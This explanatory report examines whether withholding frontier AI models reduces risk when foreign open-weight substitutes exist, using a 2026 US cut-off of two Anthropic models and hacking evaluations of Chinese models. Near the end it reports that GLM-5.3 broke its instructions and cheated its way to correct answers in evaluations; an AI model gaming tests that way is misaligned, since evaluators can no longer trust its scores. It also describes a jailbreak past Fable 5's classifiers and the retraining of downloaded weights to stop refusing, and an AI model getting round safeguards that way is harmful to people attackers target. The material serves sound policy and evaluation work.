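# Does Withholding or Shutting Off a Frontier AI Model Reduce Risk When Foreign Substitutes Exist?

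## What does withholding a model involve, and what counts as a substitute?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most companies that build them are American or Chinese. The skill in programming or biology that makes a model worth paying for can also help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen, so companies and governments sometimes deny access to some or all potential users. Access denial can mean not releasing a model, limiting who can use it, or withdrawing it after release. Whether this reduces risk depends a good deal on what the people denied access do next. If a foreign supplier offers them something nearly as good, the risk may hardly fall, or it may shift elsewhere.

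### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that a computer uses to turn a user's request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

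With a closed model, every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the developer can therefore update safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, revoke a user's access or shut the system down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things. It cannot even see how the model is used unless a hosting company agrees to help, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Websites that distribute weights can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says this is a real barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated one can still find a copy elsewhere. Users can also retrain a downloaded model so that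 it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. This point is central to the advice in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), although one of the two organisations behind it, Z.ai, is a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

Control over a closed model is also incomplete. Attackers still use prompts to bypass closed models' safeguards at a high rate, and a request to find bugs in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. Attackers could also steal the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025.

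### Five forms of access denial

The forms of withholding below are ordered roughly from taking nothing away from existing users to disabling a system that a particular customer already relies on.

**No release.** The company normally decides whether to release a model. Mills (2026) reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe. Government bodies have recognised limits on open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for them to trigger such a limit. Not releasing a model doesn't stop the company from using it or a rival from training its own.

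**Release to vetted users.** Here too the company usually chooses who gets access. In September 2026 Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly give access to selected people who defend computer systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that companies set these tiers ad hoc, with no shared standard and little recourse for anyone denied access. The company also depends on recipients not to share their access.

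A government can use its export-control powers to order a company to **block users by country or nationality**. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. A company can enforce such an order only to the extent that it knows who its users are, and a blocked user may buy access through an intermediary.

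**Withdrawal from everyone.** Anthropic answered that order by suspending both models for all customers, because it saw no clean way to sort them by nationality. The company made the decision, but a government had left it little choice. After a withdrawal, users still have what they already obtained, including code they wrote, flaws they found, and stored answers that somebody could use to train another model (distillation).

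**Remote shut-off of one customer.** A supplier can cut off a customer's access remotely, and the supplier's government may be able to order it to do so. European buyers are worried enough about this that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend service. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can't be cut off this way.

No form of access denial affects weights that people have already downloaded. This applies to the restricted model and, more importantly, to every open-weight competitor. An American order to an American company, for example, does not remove a Chinese model from a server in Brazil.

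### What makes a substitute adequate

People who lose access to a model need a substitute that is good enough for their task, even if it is weaker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accordingly defines a substitute as adequate for a specified capability and actor over a specified period.

Whether one model is capable enough to replace another depends on the task, so no single figure for the capability gap, in months or in points, can cover every task. A model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for running a whole intrusion, in which the attacker has to get in, move through the network, and adapt when something breaks. RUSI observed in mid-2026 that some open-weight models had come close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, but closed models kept an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. In biology, the gap on some questions was small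 even earlier. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten laboratory know-how, as Zhang recounts.

Who uses the model matters as much. Running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the risk of deliberate misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and how long they can wait. An intelligence service scores high on all six, while a lone fraudster may score high only on the last. Skill can also make up for a weaker model. In late 2025, by Anthropic's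 account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and custom software built around it to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

Commey calls the moment at which a user first has a working substitute the "substitute time". A user can develop a model, steal one, distill one, buy access through a middleman, or pick up a foreign or competing release, and the fastest of these routes determines the substitute time. If a route requires weights, hardware and trained staff, the user has to wait for the slowest of the three. An open-weight release can therefore cut the wait to almost nothing for a group that already has the hardware and staff, but leave it at many months for a group that lacks them.

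Foreign governments can also restrict access to their companies' models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now offer cheaper models that customers can run themselves. Xi Jinping has endorsed both openness and "controllability" in the same speech. In July 2026, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that the proposal would cover transferring a model or deploying it on servers abroad, but would exempt use through apps and websites, which a Chinese company can still monitor and cut off. Beijing would thus keep control over the kind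 of access that nobody can later revoke. Supply continues for now, as *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies had clearance for overseas use within days.

### Three dangers, three roles for a substitute

A substitute can most directly restore the risk of misuse by criminals or small groups, though how fully it does so is an open question. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when a company could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without adding to misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues thought the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. The same conditions are relevant to withholding, because a criminal who has never heard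 of the better foreign model, or cannot get it running, loses some capability when the familiar one is withdrawn.

When the risk is that a rival state gains a military or intelligence advantage, the relevant substitute is the best model that state can use, even if the public can't use it. Withholding an American model from China denies China the difference in capability between that model and its own best one, as long as Chinese agencies have not stolen or distilled the American model. A country with no large developer of its own, which may well be an ally, loses far more from the same restriction.

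The idea of substitution applies least well to accidents and loss of control. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, grow with the number of people exposed, so users who switch to a foreign model are still exposed and may have weaker safeguards. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A rival's model is a separate source of this danger. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double it. Restricting the first model doesn't reduce the second model's 1%, but the second model's existence doesn't make the first one's 1% harmless. Refusing to release a model also doesn't remove the danger from using it inside the company. Whether weights are open may matter less for loss of control than for misuse, since Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence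 that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does.

### Marginal risk and displaced risk

Kapoor and colleagues introduced the concept of marginal risk to debates about open models. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. In their six-step method, an analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. When they applied the method themselves, they found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but a great deal from sexual images made of real people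 without their consent, because anyone could tune a model to depict a chosen victim. The finding on software flaws was about models from early 2024 and should not be assumed to hold for those of 2026.

Whether a release appears to add risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Williams and colleagues list several in use, among them human performance, the models of some past year, a company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Almost any release looks harmless when compared with competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the systems they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. Small increases also compound. If each of ten successive releases raises total risk by 2%, the total ends up about 22% higher, even though each increase looked acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier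 AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide this kind of rise. The method is hard to apply to loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the level of risk without language models, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

A restriction can remove the marginal risk of one model without lowering overall risk. Some of the risk may be displaced, meaning that it moves to another supplier, place or victim. If the blocked users would have done an amount of harm H with the restricted model, the harm that remains is L × k × H. Here L is the leakage, the share of their use that continues through another supplier or route, and k is the harm each continuing use does relative to the harm it would have done with the restricted model. With leakage of 60% and a substitute half as dangerous, 30% of the harm remains.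 With leakage of 90% and a substitute whose missing safeguards make it 1.2 times as dangerous, harm rises to 108% of its original level. This calculation leaves out the protective work that blocked users can no longer do.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative would displace a good deal of demand to unofficial channels and to providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of cybersecurity leaders at 302 organisations, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is decent evidence that employees get around workplace bans, but much weaker evidence about would-be attackers, who are fewer and want different things. Gomes also accepts that monitored cloud access at subsidised prices would keep more users where somebody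 can audit them.

### "Someone else will supply it" and "delay is worth having"

One of the two intuitions behind much of the argument over withholding a model is that someone else will supply a comparable one. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, while American export restrictions limited its access to chips, and claimed performance near that of the leading closed models. If a comparable model is going to exist anyway, the company that holds back loses customers and its government loses influence, with very little gain in safety. Some developers accept a version of this argument in their policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already crossed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small".

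The other intuition is that delay is valuable. The world will be better prepared for a capability that arrives next year than for the same capability today, if someone uses the year to repair software, build detection tools or stock medicines. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess the model. Someone who is certain that a foreign developer will catch up in eight months can still think the delay justifies large sacrifices.

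These views conflict less than their holders tend to suppose, because a substitute that is certain to come may still come late. They do conflict over who has to wait. Commey starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to the capability. If a well-funded attacker has a working substitute within weeks, and the volunteers who maintain widely used software need a year to get one, most of the delay falls on the volunteers.

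## What happened when the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models, off the market for eighteen days. Four days after the cut-off began, a Chinese company published a free alternative. The usage data only weakly support the claim that users who lose an American model switch to a foreign one, though some critics of export controls cite the episode as proof of it. The data also contain almost no information about danger.

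### From release to shut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers screening its conversations. When a classifier blocks a risky request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

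Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people to describe what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to the company, they gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.

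### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He did not order Anthropic to shut the models off. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. It also explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give the models to a French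 engineer even if the engineer was in San Francisco.

Anthropic already refused service to users in China, so it had some way to enforce a rule based on location, but it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Americans also lost access.

The government's legal authority to do this is unsettled. Lutnick relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. BIS had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering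 a bill to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

### The disputed reasons

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave one the next day. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported Sacks as saying that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The two sides also disagreed about whether the company had told officials that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat.

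Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much this let the model do. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

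Anthropic reported on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it tested.

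If the tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk, and a foreign substitute for what it unlocked was already available for download. Officials were also worried about a larger risk. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that one official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the capability of Mythos. Anthropic and the official could both be correct, because they were making different comparisons. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce, while the official compared the whole underlying model, as it would be if its safeguards failed completely, with its rivals.

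Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, sees two theories of control behind this dispute. A government can restrict a model only when its marginal risk is large, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are available elsewhere. The first theory keeps controls rare but requires officials to know in detail what every competing model can do. The second is easier to administer and could cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for it is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

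The evidence for a second reported motive, **Chinese access**, is thin. Albergotti cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It remained unclear which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their discussions of the order. Herrera and Nolan relayed a Washington Post report that officials were alarmed when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One of the added organisations was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

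The charge that the cutoff was politically motivated rests mainly on Anthropic's earlier disputes with the Trump administration. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump then barred federal agencies from using its models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a judge blocked the federal ban as retaliation for protected speech, but an appeals court sided with the military in April, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, warned in Breaking Defense (2026) that people could easily see the new controls as persecution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has filed briefs supporting Anthropic,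 accused the administration of singling the company out but left open whether this order was punishment or just a bad security measure.

Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. Some evidence supports him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The government has not published the evaluation, or a standard that outsiders could use to check whether it treated Anthropic as it would treat anyone else.

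### The return, and GPT-5.6

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

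Anthropic had trained a new classifier but had not changed the underlying model. The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, by the company's own figures. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

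Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. The other three are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, so Anthropic was in effect asking the industry to adopt the argument it had made to Lutnick on 12 June.

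OpenAI, meanwhile, held back a model without being ordered to. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, but at the government's request gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents this as a short-term step that should not become the default. The public got the models on 9 July. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, though Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, described it as a response to pressure from the administration. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate. The limits on GPT-5.6 somewhat weaken the charge that the administration was targeting only Anthropic. They also meant that most users could not use the newest American alternative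 during the last days of the cut-off.

### Where the users went

The cut-off was abrupt and few customers can have planned for it, so it resembles a natural experiment: an outside event changes one thing, and researchers can look at what people do next. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post that compiled OpenRouter's daily data, gives these shares of weekly traffic:

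| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi combined | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The timing appears to support the post's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's share. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June under a licence that lets anyone use them, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.ai's announcement, quoted by SemiAnalysis, advertised "no regional limits". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the release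 the market's reply to Washington and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may have chosen its marketing and the exact release date in response to the order, but it could not have built the 753-billion-parameter model overnight.

The table gives reasons for doubt. Anthropic's 20.7% share comes from the week it launched Fable 5, and measured from the week before, its share fell by 1.5 percentage points instead of 3.1. Total OpenRouter traffic also grew, from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week to 32 trillion in the last. Anthropic's traffic therefore rose even as its share fell, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 launched to 5.6 trillion while it was switched off.

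The weekly table's zero for GLM is also misleading. The post's daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so the table seems to count only GLM-5.2. On the daily figures, Z.ai's share rose from a little under 2% to about 7%. That is still a large jump, but the timing does not match the cut-off. In the three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, traffic to GLM-5.1 fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was below normal on the Monday too. Use of Z.ai's models rose sharply on 16 June, the day the company published GLM-5.2. Developers seem to have been responding to a new, cheap and capable model, and many might have tried it even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

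Chinese models as a group did not gain share either. The combined share of Z.ai and the other four Chinese companies was 67.6% in the week of the order and 65.8% two weeks later. GLM's growth matches the losses of its Chinese competitors better than it matches Anthropic's, although these totals can't show which users switched. The larger shift to Chinese models had come earlier. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found in April that Chinese open-weight developers had grown in twelve months from almost nothing to more than half of the traffic it tracked.

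OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, and token counts favour cheap models used in bulk. A later OpenRouter ranking has no Anthropic model in its top ten. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a similar service but measures spending as well as tokens. In June, Anthropic received 61% of spending and processed 32% of tokens. Its share of spending was down from 65% in May but level with April. GLM-5.2's daily volume grew about fiftyfold in the two weeks after its release, yet the four leading American developers still received 95% of spending. Customers seem to have kept paying for American models for their most valuable work.

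They could do so because the order left every other Anthropic model running. In its four days on Vercel, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Most of its users had been working with something else a week earlier and could go straight back to it. Switching would be much harder if companies had spent a year building the model into their products.

### What eighteen days can show about risk

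Developers doing ordinary programming had substitutes almost immediately, with Opus 4.8 available the same evening and GLM-5.2 within days. This is good evidence that withholding one model from the general public does little to stop everyday coding, and that a well-timed foreign release can win customers quickly.

The shut-off is poor evidence about attackers. The traffic figures don't distinguish criminals from students, and they omit anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. The June data measure leakage among ordinary developers, which may be very different from leakage among people who would do damage. A count of cyberattacks for those weeks would also be inconclusive, because victims may discover an intrusion long afterwards and an attacker who found a flaw on 10 June could still use it on 20 June. The shut-off also applied to everyone at once, so there was no group with access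 to compare against. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order as written, Americans could have been that group.

The effect on risk also differed by capability. Substitutes for what the Amazon researchers extracted were already public, so switching off Fable 5 removed little or no risk if Anthropic's tests were sound. The full hacking ability of Mythos 5 had no public equivalent. If a China-linked group had access, the order may have taken away an ability the group could not have replaced with a Chinese model. The order also took Mythos 5 from the vetted organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws.

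Cutting off Fable 5 could have reduced risk only if somebody would otherwise have found a much broader jailbreak before 1 July. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found one, but the public had been unable to attack the model for most of the three weeks since its release.

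## How far behind are the foreign substitutes?

When the United States cut off Mythos 5 in June 2026, no public model matched its full hacking ability. That summer, British government testers put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. By autumn, a newer Chinese model had come close to Mythos Preview, the April 2026 forerunner of Mythos 5, at turning software flaws into working attacks.

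### Turning scores into months

To measure the lag, testers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and several older closed models. They find the earliest closed model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model from June matches a closed model from February, the lag is four months.

Testers often first have to combine several tests into one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which had ordered the June cut-off, does this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%.

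A lag calculated this way measures how long open-weight developers took to match February's frontier models, but a government withholding a model in June wants to know how long somebody will take to match that model. The two lags will be the same only if the followers keep pace with the leaders.

### The tests of summer 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks need only a general technical background, while eight would normally require more than ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which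 were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when new.

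These results give the range of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. Another study compared models by how long the hacking tasks they could complete would take a human. It put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts don't help much if every run stalls at the same step.

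Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger model, on 16 July. A week later, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment that included ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench gives the model each flaw and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from it. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they like. The leading American score in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

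| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is enough to worry a small company with poor defences, since an attacker can keep trying. But the model started with a foothold inside the simulated network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open.

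AISI probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, because it did not look for the prompts and tools that would get the most out of them. It also ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. For the American models, the testers switched off the filters that surround the public versions. That is the right way to compare raw capability, but the right-hand column therefore describes models that ordinary customers cannot buy.

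The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and found much the same pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to do so, according to the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 solved none of a harder set of tasks that require finding new flaws in real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

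### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview suddenly widened the gap. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics who thought the two models were equal were looking at results for an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

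A jump like this can leave the measured lag unchanged while making the wait for a substitute much longer. In June, the usual method put GLM-5.2 four months behind because it matched a model from February. Yet in CAISI's tests it scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview. If open-weight developers had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed seven months on top of that lag to match Mythos Preview, because it was so far above the trend. An open-weight equivalent would then have arrived between March and June 2027.

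Z.ai got close much sooner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to further training. If so, a developer can make a model much better at hacking in two months without making it larger.

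Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help. This finding serves Anthropic's interests, because the company competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that others would soon catch up. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, says more cautiously that GLM-5.3 comes near Mythos Preview.

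Testers without Anthropic's stake also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Irregular recorded successful multi-stage attacks by the model, but in separate evaluations caught it breaking its instructions. The title of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) is a reason to check how a model earned its score.

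The most concrete demonstration comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), by Epoch AI staff. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users, and the researchers had GLM-5.3 work backward from such fixes to the flaws. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The fixes gave the model a large hint about where to look, but real attackers can read them too.

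Epoch AI's broader index gives a less clear answer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the index places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts back from late October, which gives a date around Mythos Preview's launch in April.

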